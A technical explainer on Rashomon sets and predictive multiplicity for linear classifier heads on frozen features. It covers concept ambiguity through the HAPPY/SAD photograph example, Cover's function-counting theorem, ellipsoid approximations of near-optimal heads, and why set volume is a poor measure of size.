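# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity among classifiers on frozen features

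## Many classifiers that fit the same labels

A Rashomon set is the collection of all models of a given kind that fit some labelled data almost as well as the best one. Models in the set can have nearly identical scores on those data but give opposite answers for a particular input, which is called predictive multiplicity. This matters in practice because people now build many classifiers by freezing the weights of a large trained network and fitting a simple classifier to its output with a few labelled examples. Many simple classifiers usually fit so few examples almost equally well, and some of them may track a different concept from the one the labeller had in mind.

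Suppose that, in a set of photographs, every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and every other face has the word SAD. Someone labels the first group positive and the second negative. A classifier that responds only to the expression (a face-reader) gets every label right, and so does one that responds only to the lettering (a word-reader). The two give opposite answers for a smiling face with SAD written across it. The labels would be the same whether the labeller wanted an emotion detector or a text reader.

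Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, described this case in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, and the company built a benchmark called HappyFaces around it. It has a labelled set, in which word and expression always match, and an unlabelled set that also contains mismatched photographs. An algorithm must return two classifiers, one for each concept, without being told which unlabelled photographs are mismatched. The task is hard when the mix rate, the share of mismatched photographs in the unlabelled set, is low, because most unlabelled photographs then resemble the labelled ones. At a mix rate of 10%, nine in ten do.

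In the example, the labelled photographs are the source data, and the photographs the classifier will have to work on are the target data. Concept ambiguity means that the labelled examples fit two or more concepts that differ on other inputs. When the intended feature and another feature agree on every labelled example, researchers call this a complete spurious correlation, although calling it "spurious" assumes that somebody has already decided which feature the classifier should use.

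Even counting two features is a human choice. Armstrong's other example in the AXRP interview stacks one handwritten digit on another, with a pair of zeros labelled "zero" and a pair of ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, since the upper left curve of either zero is enough to sort the images. Which features matter depends on which of them give different labels on the unlabelled data. If that data includes mixed pairs, such as a zero over a one, the top and bottom digits become the useful candidates. Images in which half a digit has changed would make other features useful.

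### The head, the loss and the tolerance

Write $\phi(x)$ for the frozen representation of an input $x$: the list of numbers that the pretrained network produces for it, with the network's weights no longer changing. A linear head consists of a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. It computes the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

and assigns the positive class when the score is above zero. The same object goes by the name of probe when $\phi(x)$ comes from a network's inner activations. To fit a head, one minimises a loss, a number that grows as the scores get worse. A common choice for labels $y_i = \pm 1$ is the logistic loss,

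$$\hat L(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s(x_i)}\right).$$

The Rashomon set then contains every head whose loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss $\hat L^{*}$ that any head in the class attains:

$$\hat R_\varepsilon = \{(w,b) : \hat L(w,b) \le \hat L^{*} + \varepsilon\}.$$

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives this definition for models in general, and here it is applied to heads. It defines the empirical Rashomon set, because it uses the loss on the labelled examples. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) distinguishes this from the true Rashomon set, which uses the expected loss over the distribution the examples come from. The two sets can differ a good deal when there are few labels. In the HAPPY/SAD case, the face-reader and the word-reader both belong to the true set as well,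 so even a million more matching photographs would not rule out either one.

A toy version of the photographs shows what the set looks like. The representation has two coordinates, expression and lettering, each $+1$ or $-1$. On every labelled photograph both equal the label, so a head with weights $w_e$ and $w_t$ and no offset gives a score equal to the label times $w_e + w_t$, and the loss depends only on that sum. On a mismatched photograph, where the coordinates differ, the score is $w_e - w_t$ or its negative, and the labels don't constrain this difference.

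Without a limit on the weights, doubling them always lowers the loss, so no best head exists. If the length of the weight vector is capped at 5, the best head splits its weight equally and has a loss of about 0.0008. The pure face-reader $(5, 0)$ and the pure word-reader $(0, 5)$ each have a loss of about 0.0067. Any tolerance above 0.006 therefore admits both and every head between them.

The best head itself gives mismatched photographs a score of exactly zero, but this tie depends on the network encoding lettering and expression equally strongly. If the network encoded lettering twice as strongly as expression, the best head under the same cap would classify these photographs by their lettering, whatever the labeller meant.

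*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) allows the tolerance to be either a fixed number or a percentage of the best loss. A percentage can be too small for heads with few labels, because when the best loss is close to zero, the tolerance is too, and the set shrinks to almost nothing for no good reason. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines the set by the error rate and argues for a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model will do best in use. It suggests estimating that width by cross-validation, by resampling the data or from theoretical bounds on error. This is sensible as long as the data in use resemble the data at hand.

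The definition of a conflict is also a choice. Two heads can agree on every yes-or-no answer and still assign different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one person's estimated risk is 9.3% under a baseline model and 40.0% under a competitor, but the classification is the same. Its methods let the user set how good a model must be to count as a competitor and how far apart two estimates must be to count as a conflict.

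### Where the ideas come from

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to a crime give incompatible accounts of it. Breiman (2001) brought the name into statistics in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", an essay arguing that statisticians relied too heavily on assumed models of how data arise. Breiman's simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Each suggests a different set of important variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from different random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

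Breiman worried about explanation, because if many equations fit the data, none can be singled out as the one that describes nature. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates the point as being unable to determine which model generated the data. Marx and colleagues moved the concern from explanations to predictions, because by then models were helping to decide who got a loan or stayed in jail. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, they found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it on more than 17% of individuals. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen.

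In deep learning, the same problem is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The toy photographs are such a system, because the labels constrain one sum of two weights. The researchers retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. Held-out performance stayed the same, but behaviour on purpose-built stress tests varied between runs.

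D'Amour and colleagues use that variation to distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, which they call structural. Their example of a structural failure is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the image of the skin may have lacked, so the most accurate model on those data had to use it, and retraining would produce the same defect every time. A classifier that ignored the ink would have a higher loss and, with a small tolerance, would fall outside the Rashomon set. In the HAPPY/SAD case, the classifier that the labeller wanted is inside the set, along with others that fit the same labels.

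Armstrong came to the question from AI safety, worried that a system might pursue a goal that fit its training and nothing else. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer he co-wrote, illustrates the problem with the definition of death. For most of history, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together, so a stopped heart was a good enough criterion. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart hearts, and a police robot using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The primer uses the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where features that used to go together separate and a concept built on them no longer clearly applies. Concept extrapolation repairs the concept by extending it to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

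Research on Rashomon sets overlaps heavily with concept extrapolation. The Rashomon literature has exact definitions, but none of them covers what the labeller meant, which is the subject of concept extrapolation, where the mathematics is loose. Armstrong conceded on the AXRP podcast that the formalism was so general that toy examples of success were about as easy to construct as toy examples of failure, and he thought it would take experiments to find out how difficult real cases are.

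### Conflict on familiar data and conflict on new data

A standard measure of predictive multiplicity gives a falsely reassuring result on the HAPPY/SAD photographs because of where the measure checks for disagreement among classifiers.

Marx and colleagues measure conflict on the training data in two ways. Their ambiguity metric, which is different from concept ambiguity, is the share of training examples on which at least one member of the set contradicts a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single member contradicts the baseline. In one of their examples, 100 points are arranged in four groups of 25 so that no linear classifier can get more than 75 right. Four classifiers tie for best, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50% whichever one is the baseline. But for every point, at least one of the other three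 contradicts the baseline, so the ambiguity metric is 100%.

They also prove a limit. If the baseline $h_0$ has training error $\hat R(h_0)$ and the tolerance on that error is $\varepsilon$, then discrepancy satisfies

$$\delta_\varepsilon \le 2\hat R(h_0) + \varepsilon.$$

With only two classes, if two classifiers disagree about a labelled example, one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the two classifiers' combined number of mistakes.

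In the photograph example, the baseline makes no mistakes, so discrepancy is at most $\varepsilon$. Among heads that classify every label correctly, discrepancy and the ambiguity metric are both zero, and they would also be zero on matching photographs held back for validation. But the face-reader and the word-reader disagree on every mismatched photograph. If the face-reader is the baseline and the word-reader is in the set, the ambiguity metric on the target data is therefore at least as high as the mix rate.

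In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) describe the Rashomon effect as almost a synonym for underspecification, except that work on the Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity concerns data of the same kind as the training data. Their measure of underspecification requires low training error, low validation error and different predictions on data from another distribution. They therefore argue that, without added assumptions, validation accuracy on familiar data is not a reliable guide for choosing a model to use on other kinds of data.

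Predictive multiplicity can include conflicts on any input, not only on training examples, so a figure for it means little unless we know which data were used to count the conflicts. The 44% for COMPAS and a zero for HappyFaces would indicate different problems, and the problem behind the zero may well be more dangerous.

### Three reasons why heads disagree

The COMPAS figures are probably due in large part to noise. Whether a person reoffends depends on many things that no questionnaire records, so people with similar answers end up with different labels. Every head will therefore get some examples wrong, and heads with equal loss can get different ones wrong. A photo of a face halfway into a smile would cause the same problem. More labels improve the estimate of the odds for such an input, but they will not make the answer certain. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers,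 Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) advise using ordinary measures of uncertainty for this kind of disagreement, since a range of alternative interpretations adds little to them.

Concept ambiguity can arise without noise. Both readers of the HAPPY/SAD photographs are confident and consistent, and each is right about its own concept. Ganesh and colleagues trace the Rashomon effect to two losses of information, one in turning the world into a data-generating process and the other in taking a finite sample from it. Concept ambiguity does not fit neatly into that scheme, because it would remain even with an infinite sample of matching photographs. D'Amour and colleagues describe the gap as a lack of positivity, the requirement that every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. Here, the combination "smiling, SAD" has no chance of appearing. Labeling a single photograph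 with that combination would be enough to choose between the two readers for all the others like it.

Classifiers can also disagree when an input is novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data. If the toy representation had a third coordinate that was zero in every labelled photograph and large for drawings of robots, the labels would not constrain the weight on that coordinate. Heads that agree about every human face could then disagree wildly about robots, and their disagreement need not reflect rival concepts that a person would recognise. Classifiers can also agree on a novel input. Armstrong's example for AXRP is a car in a new colour, which is still plainly a car.

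The boundary between the last two is not sharp. A smiling face with the word SAD on it is a little novel too, because the parts are familiar but the pairing is new. In the toy algebra the two cases are even more alike. The features of the labelled photographs vary in only one direction, and they do not vary at all along "expression against lettering" or "robot". Disagreement among heads looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information beyond the labels.

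### What freezing the features changes

With the network frozen, only $w$ and $b$ are unknown, and the score is linear in them. The logistic loss is convex in the score, so the fitting problem is convex. This means that the loss of a weighted average of two heads is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses. If two heads are within the tolerance, every weighted average of them is too. The Rashomon set is therefore connected and has no holes, and one can move gradually from the face-reader to the word-reader without leaving it.

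There is no such guarantee for whole networks. Breiman's 32 solutions came from a very small network, and Semenova and colleagues point out that a Rashomon set in general may contain models from many separate minima. They derive an exact formula for the set's volume in linear regression. For bounded convex sets they can use randomised algorithms with known guarantees, and for other sets they rely on sampling.

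Even for linear heads, if some head classifies every label correctly, the Rashomon set is bounded only when the weights are capped or penalized. Breiman noted that such perfect separation becomes more likely as the number of features grows, and with thousands of features and a few dozen labels it is the normal case. The logistic loss and similar losses are convex, but the error rate, which people usually care about more, is not. Marx and colleagues warn that a set defined by a loss chosen for convenience can overstate or understate the multiplicity among models with a low error rate. Their own method uses the error rate directly, but *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) criticizes it as slow and limited to linear classifiers. Only the slowness is a concern for linear heads on frozen features.

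The larger limitation is that the linear heads on one frozen network are a small fraction of all the networks that would fit the labels. Each head, together with the frozen network beneath it, is a complete network, so finding two heads that fit the labels but disagree about a photograph shows that two such networks exist. Failing to find a rival head is much weaker evidence that no rival network exists. The pretrained network may have kept information about the lettering and discarded most of the information about expression, in which case no linear head can classify by expression and the set will look small. A network with different pretraining might keep both, and the labels are equally ambiguous whichever network is used.

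## What geometry says about the size of the set

For linear heads on one frozen network, linear algebra determines much about the size of the set before any head is trained. The size depends on what counts as fitting the labels. The strictest criterion, which is also the simplest to analyse, requires a head to reproduce a target score for every labelled example.

### Heads that reproduce the targets exactly

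Write the $n$ labelled feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their targets, each $+1$ or $-1$, as a vector $y$. To keep the notation short, treat the offset as one more weight, on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, and let the number of coordinates $d$ include it. A head $w$ fits exactly when

$$Xw = y.$$

If two heads satisfy this equation, their difference $v$ satisfies $Xv = 0$, so $v$ is perpendicular to every labelled feature vector. Let $r$ be the rank of $X$, the number of linearly independent labelled feature vectors. The solutions of $Xv = 0$ form a space of dimension $d - r$, so the exactly fitting heads, if there are any, form a flat space of the same dimension, such as a line or a plane. With 1,000 coordinates and 20 labelled examples, this space has at least 980 dimensions. Adding a labelled example reduces the dimension by one if its feature vector is not a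 linear combination of the earlier ones. If it is such a combination and its target is consistent with theirs, the set of exactly fitting heads stays the same.

The shortest head in this flat space, $w_0$, is perpendicular to all the differences $v$ and so lies in the span of the labelled vectors. Every other fitting head is $w_0 + v$, and by Pythagoras its squared length is $|w_0|^2 + |v|^2$. Now split a new input's feature vector $x$ into a part inside the span and a part $x_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Because $v$ is perpendicular to the inside part, the score is

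$$w \cdot x = w_0 \cdot x + v \cdot x_\perp.$$

Suppose the weights may have length at most $R$. Then $v$ has length at most $\sqrt{R^2 - |w_0|^2}$, and $v \cdot x_\perp$ is largest when $v$ points along $x_\perp$, where it equals the product of the two lengths. The scores that fitting heads give to $x$ are therefore exactly those in the interval

$$w_0 \cdot x \;\pm\; |x_\perp|\sqrt{R^2 - |w_0|^2}.$$

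Some head reaches each end, and shortening $v$ gives everything in between.

The toy photographs give a numerical example if they have a third coordinate that is zero for every photograph and non-zero for drawings of robots. We leave out the offset. A smiling face with HAPPY on it is $(1,1,0)$, with target $+1$. An unsmiling face with SAD on it is $(-1,-1,0)$, with target $-1$. Both examples impose the same condition, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so $r = 1$ and the fitting heads fill a plane in three-dimensional space. (With an offset, the second example would fix the offset at zero, and the heads would still fill a plane.) The shortest head is $w_0 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, with squared length $\tfrac12$. If $R = 1$, the square root in the formula is 0.707.

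Every fitting head gives the matching photograph $(1,1,0)$ a score of exactly 1. For the smiling face with SAD on it, $(1,-1,0)$, $w_0$ gives a score of zero. This vector is perpendicular to the span and has length 1.414, so its score can be anything from $-1$ to 1. The head $(1,0,0)$, which uses only the face, gives 1, and $(0,1,0)$, which uses only the word, gives $-1$. The score for the robot drawing $(0,0,1)$ can be anything from $-0.707$, given by $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-0.707)$, to $0.707$, given by $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0.707)$.

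The robot's interval is narrower only because its vector is shorter. If we scale the mismatched photograph's vector to length 1, the photograph's score can also vary by up to 0.707 in either direction. A wide interval is therefore evidence only that an input has a large component outside the span of the labelled examples.

An input that is only partly outside the span can still have a settled class. A smiling face with no word on it is $(1,0,0)$. Its score under $w_0$ is $\tfrac12$ and its interval at $R = 1$ runs from 0 to 1, so no fitting head calls it negative. That changes as soon as the cap rises. The head $(-0.1, 1.1, 0)$, whose length is about 1.10, fits both labels and counts a smile slightly against the positive class. In general, heads begin to disagree about the class of $x$ once

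$$R^2 > |w_0|^2 + \frac{(w_0 \cdot x)^2}{|x_\perp|^2}.$$

With no cap on length, the heads that fit the labels disagree about every input with a component outside the span. The size of the set therefore depends heavily on the cap $R$. The labels give a lower limit for $R$, because no head shorter than $w_0$ fits them, but no upper limit.

### Labellings that a head can produce

A classifier only has to put each example on the right side of zero, so exact targets ask for more than most people want. If we drop them, the question becomes one of counting. There are $2^n$ ways to sort $n$ points into two classes, and a linear head can produce some of them. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted these for points in general position, which means that any $d$ or fewer of the feature vectors are linearly independent. The formula, which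 people usually cite from a paper Cover published in 1965, is

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

A straight line with an offset has $d = 3$, so by the formula it can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's four corners. In the other two, opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

The proof is by induction, adding one point at a time. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) uses the same induction. A head that produces a given labelling of $n$ points also puts the new point on one side or the other, so the old labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some head producing it gives the new point a score of zero, because a tiny tilt of that head can move the point to either side. Heads that score the new point zero lie in a space with one dimension fewer, so $C(n,d-1)$ labellings extend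 in both ways. Hence $C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$, and the formula follows.

When $n$ is at most $d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so $C(n,d) = 2^n$ and heads can produce every labelling. Now take $n$ labelled points and $m$ new ones, all in general position, with $n + m \le d$. Heads can produce all $2^{n+m}$ joint labellings, so all $2^m$ labellings of the new points remain possible whatever labels the first $n$ have. Linear algebra gives the same result directly, because the $n + m$ feature vectors are linearly independent and the equations for any set of targets have a solution. With 1,000 coordinates and 20 labelled examples, one could label 980 new inputs in any way and find a single head that fits those labels and the original 20.

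This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the count includes heads with weight vectors of any length. If two inputs have feature vectors 0.01 apart, a head that scores one $+1$ and the other $-1$ needs a weight vector at least 200 long, since $w \cdot (x - x') = 2$. Most of the $2^{980}$ labellings probably separate some pairs of near neighbours, and no ordinary training run would return the heads that produce them. The result does show that the known labels alone rule out no labelling of the new inputs. Any restriction comes from the length of the weights, the training algorithm or some other preference.

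With more labels than dimensions, the new inputs begin to settle, though slowly. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two heads that both fit the labels put it in different classes. If the labels are a random choice among the labellings that heads can produce, the probability of this is

$$\frac{C(n,d-1)}{C(n,d)}.$$

For large $d$, the ratio stays near 1 until $n$ reaches $2d$ and then falls as $1/(n/d - 1)$. Half of new points are still ambiguous at three labels per dimension, and a tenth are at eleven. The corner at $2d$ is sharp only in the limit of large $d$; with 100 dimensions and 200 labels, the exact formula gives about 89%. Cover remarked that people generally expect a "large number" of training patterns to leave no doubt about a new one, and that this expectation is misleading for random labels.

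Real labels are not random, and Cover left out two things that matter for them: examples of a class tend to bunch together, and training algorithms tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap. Suppose we flip the sign of every negatively labelled vector, so that a fitting head gives all the labelled vectors positive scores. Every fitting head must then also give a positive score to any non-zero sum of these vectors with non-negative coefficients. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, no other inputs are certain to be positive. Bunching helps because new members of a tight, well-sampled class may often be such sums, or close to them. But these sums always lie in the span of the labelled vectors, and among the toy photographs only exact multiples of $(1,1,0)$ qualify.

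General position is the other weak assumption, because real data tend to lie near structures of much lower dimension than the surrounding space. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the count to such data. Their results hold for almost any map from inputs to features, so they suit frozen representations. If every set of $s$ labelled vectors is linearly independent but some set of $s + 1$ is not, and the rank is $r$, then the number of possible labellings lies between $C(n,s)$ and $C(n,r)$. When labelled and new inputs all come from one component of the data whose features span $s$ dimensions, the probability of ambiguity is $C(n,s-1)/C(n,s)$, which is Cover's ratio with $s$ in place of $d$. If the features have 1,000 coordinates but photographs of one kind span only 50 dimensions, the threshold for those photographs is 100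 labels instead of the 2,000 given by the original theory.

This result holds only for familiar inputs. Häberle and Bölcskei also consider a new input from a component whose features do not all lie in the span of the components in the training data. Such an input is ambiguous with probability 1 for every $n$. In the toy example, the matching photographs span a single dimension, so one label determines the class of all of them, but mismatched photographs lie outside that dimension and stay ambiguous.

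### Heads whose loss is nearly the lowest

People usually fit a head by minimising a loss, and the Rashomon set consists of the heads whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As with the uncapped toy heads, the logistic loss has no minimum when the examples are perfectly separable. If $w$ classifies every example correctly, every $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ is positive, so multiplying $w$ by a factor $t$ makes each term $\log(1 + e^{-t\, y_i\, w \cdot x_i})$ shrink as $t$ grows. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, because each term is positive at any finite $t$.

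The training data for probes is often linearly separable. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted unpenalised logistic probes for 148 object concepts to the activations of ResNet50, an image network, with 50 positive and 50 negative examples per concept. A linear head could separate the training examples perfectly for all 148. The weights then grow for as long as the optimiser runs, so the researchers kept only their direction, which also depends on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent approaches the direction with the widest margin between the classes, while Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, reaches a noticeably different direction.

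The infimum of the loss is zero, and scaling up any separating direction far enough brings its loss below any positive $\varepsilon$. The Rashomon set therefore contains some multiple of every head that gets the labels right, including the implausible ones in Cover's count. Reducing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ doesn't exclude any of these directions and only requires larger multiples.

Adding a penalty restores a minimum. Take

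$$L(w) = \hat L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2,$$

where $\hat L$ is the average logistic loss, as before, and $\lambda > 0$. Call the unique minimiser $\hat w$. The gradient is zero there, so to second order the loss at a nearby head $\hat w + \delta$ is

$$L(\hat w + \delta) \approx L(\hat w) + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1 - p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I,$$

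where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and $p_i$ is the probability of the positive class that $\hat w$ assigns to example $i$. In this approximation, the heads within the tolerance are those with $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta \le \varepsilon$. They form an ellipsoid around $\hat w$, long in the directions where the loss is flat and short where it is steep.

To find how much the score at $x$ can vary, substitute $u = H^{1/2}\delta$. The condition becomes $|u| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so the ellipsoid turns into a ball, and the change in score $\delta \cdot x$ becomes $u \cdot H^{-1/2}x$. This is largest when $u$ points along $H^{-1/2}x$. The score at $x$ therefore ranges over

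$$\hat w \cdot x \;\pm\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x^\top H^{-1} x}.$$

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, prove the lower half of this formula and give the head that attains it, $\hat w - \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\, H^{-1}x / \sqrt{x^\top H^{-1}x}$. They want to show people rejected by a model, for a loan say, what changes would earn approval even if the lender switched to an equally good model. Their method also applies to the last layer of a network whose earlier layers are frozen. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, derive the same kind of ellipsoid for the last layer of an image classifier, where storing $H$ can be the main difficulty.

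Outside the span of the labelled vectors, the first part of $H$ is zero and only $\lambda I$ remains. The quantity under the root then splits in two:

$$x^\top H^{-1} x = x_\parallel^\top H^{-1} x_\parallel + \frac{|x_\perp|^2}{\lambda},$$

where $x_\parallel$ is the part of $x$ inside the span. An input entirely outside the span has a score within $|x_\perp|\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$ of zero. This is the earlier result for exact fit with $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$ in place of $\sqrt{R^2 - |w_0|^2}$, and again the labels have no influence on the width. For networks trained without a penalty, where $H$ may have no inverse, Turbal and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity, $\alpha I$, as a standard numerical fix. In directions that the training data never touch, though, $\alpha$ is all there is. Making it a hundred times smaller makes the range of scores there ten times wider.

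In the toy example with $\lambda = \varepsilon = 0.01$, the best head is about $(1.96, 1.96, 0)$. Near-optimal heads give scores from $-2$ to 2 on the mismatched photograph $(1,-1,0)$ and stay within 1.41 of zero on the robot drawing. On the matching photograph, the ellipsoid gives a range of about 3.0 to 4.8. The heads that give the two extreme scores on the mismatched photograph are about $(2.96, 0.96, 0)$ and $(0.96, 2.96, 0)$, so each uses both features, in a ratio of roughly three to one. No head that uses only the face feature is in the set, since the best one has a loss 0.033 above the minimum, more than three times the tolerance. Near-optimal heads can therefore give opposite answers on every mismatched photograph even though none of them uses only one concept.

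The ellipsoid is a decent approximation here. For the matching photograph, the exact range is about 3.1 to 4.9. Outside the span, the quadratic formula is exact because only the penalty changes there. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) tested the fit on a related class of models, which add up one-variable functions, and found that enlarging the ellipsoid by about 5% was enough to cover the true Rashomon set on FICO, a credit-risk dataset.

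### Why volume is a poor measure of size

An ellipsoid has a volume, which looks like the natural answer to the question of how large the set is. In $d$ dimensions it is

$$V = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}\cdot\frac{(2\varepsilon)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and $\det H$ is the product of the curvatures along the ellipsoid's axes. For ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $C|w|^2$, the loss is exactly quadratic and so the ellipsoid is exact. Semenova and colleagues give its volume as

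$$V = \frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\varepsilon^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + C}},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $X$, which measure how far the labelled vectors spread in each direction. The two formulas agree, because here $H = 2(X^\top X + C I)$ and the factors of 2 cancel.

The labels do not appear in the ridge formula, and Semenova and colleagues call ridge regression unusual in this respect. Shuffling the labels at random would not change the volume for a given tolerance or the width of the range of scores at any input. Only the centre of each range, $\hat w \cdot x$, would move. Heads disagree about the class of an input when its range includes zero, so two labellings of the same photographs can have equal volumes and very different amounts of disagreement.

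A worse problem is that the volume depends on the units of the features. If we multiply one coordinate by 10 and divide every head's weight on it by 10, no score changes, but the volume falls to a tenth of what it was. Doubling all 1,000 coordinates of a representation in this way shrinks the volume by a factor of about $10^{301}$. The range of scores does not change, because if the features become $Ax$ for an invertible matrix $A$, the Hessian becomes $A H A^\top$ and $x^\top H^{-1}x$ keeps its value. This assumes that the penalty changes along with the weights. Applying the plain penalty $\lambda |w|^2$ to the rescaled features changes which heads have a low penalty, and so gives a different set with different predictions.

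High dimension also magnifies the effect of small errors on volume. A 5% enlargement, of the kind that sufficed for the credit data, widens each range of scores by only 5% but multiplies the volume by $1.05^d$, which is more than $10^{21}$ for 1,000 dimensions.

When $C = 0$ and the features are linearly dependent, the labels leave some directions free, so some singular values are zero and the volume is infinite. Semenova and colleagues suggest avoiding this by replacing the features with their most significant principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it would be a serious mistake for studying concept ambiguity. For the labelled toy photographs, the replacement keeps the sum of expression and lettering and discards the direction in which the face-reader and the word-reader differ.

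The Rashomon ratio is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the whole class of models. Semenova and colleagues use it mainly to argue that simple accurate models are likely to exist. Changing units doesn't affect the ratio if the change applies to both volumes. But the class of all linear heads has infinite volume, so a researcher must either restrict the class or choose a probability measure over the models. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* chooses a measure and defines the ratio as the probability of the Rashomon set. The ratio then depends on the restriction or measure chosen. If the class is a $d$-dimensional ball of heads that already contains the Rashomon set, doubling the ball's radius divides the ratio by $2^d$ without adding any near-optimal heads.

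Semenova and colleagues recognise that reparameterising models can inflate or deflate the volume, as when a model includes a person's age in both years and days. They propose a "pattern Rashomon ratio" instead, which is the number of distinct patterns of answers that near-optimal models produce on the dataset, divided by the number that all models in the class produce. This ratio doesn't depend on units, but it is not very informative when there are few labels. Suppose there are 20 labelled examples in general position, with at least 20 coordinates, and a tolerance of one mistake. Heads can produce all 1,048,576 patterns, of which 21 contain at most one mistake, so the ratio is 21 in 1,048,576 whatever the features and labels are.

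Counting disagreement on a stated set of inputs, separate from the labelled ones, avoids most of these troubles. In the ellipsoid approximation, some near-optimal head contradicts the best head about $x$ when

$$|\hat w \cdot x| < \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x^\top H^{-1}x},$$

and the share of target inputs that meet this condition is the ambiguity metric on the target data, with $\hat w$ as the baseline. For toy photographs it equals the mix rate, and for a collection full of robot drawings it would be high as well. The figure still depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$, and with a weak enough penalty it approaches 100% for any inputs that are even slightly outside the span. A reader can at least interpret it, provided that whoever reports it also states the tolerance, the penalty and the inputs.

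### How many heads can disagree with one another

Teney and colleagues define the "degree of underspecification" as the volume of a particular set of models divided by the volume of the whole model class. The set is the largest one in which every model has low training and validation risk and any two models give different binary predictions with probability close to 1 on data from outside the training distribution.

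With two classes, three classifiers cannot all disagree with one another about the same input, because at least two of them must give the same answer. At most two of the three pairs disagree on each input, so the three disagreement rates add up to at most 2. They cannot all exceed two thirds, let alone approach 1. Read strictly, the definition's condition on disagreement therefore allows a subset of at most two models. Two points in a continuous space of weights have no volume, so the degree of underspecification would be zero for every dataset.

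A similar upper bound applies to larger groups. If $a$ out of $k$ classifiers call an input positive, $a(k - a)$ pairs disagree about it. The number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the group splits as evenly as possible. The average disagreement rate over all pairs is therefore at most two thirds for four classifiers and 60% for five, and the bound falls towards one half as the group grows.

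If the definition required only that any two members differ on some inputs, nearly every near-optimal head would qualify, once we treat multiples of a head as the same classifier. The resulting quantity would again be a Rashomon ratio, with the same dependence on the chosen measure. Requiring any two members to disagree on about half of the inputs makes more sense. If several features are independent of one another in the target data and each is positive half the time, heads that each read a different feature will disagree in pairs on half of the inputs, and there can be more than two such heads.

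This is also closer to what Teney and colleagues do in practice. Their algorithm trains several models at once and pushes their input gradients, the directions in which each model's output changes fastest, to be perpendicular to one another. They take the number of models they can train under these constraints as an indication of the degree of underspecification. For a linear head that takes the frozen features as inputs, the gradient is $w$, and one can work out how many mutually perpendicular heads fit a set of targets exactly.

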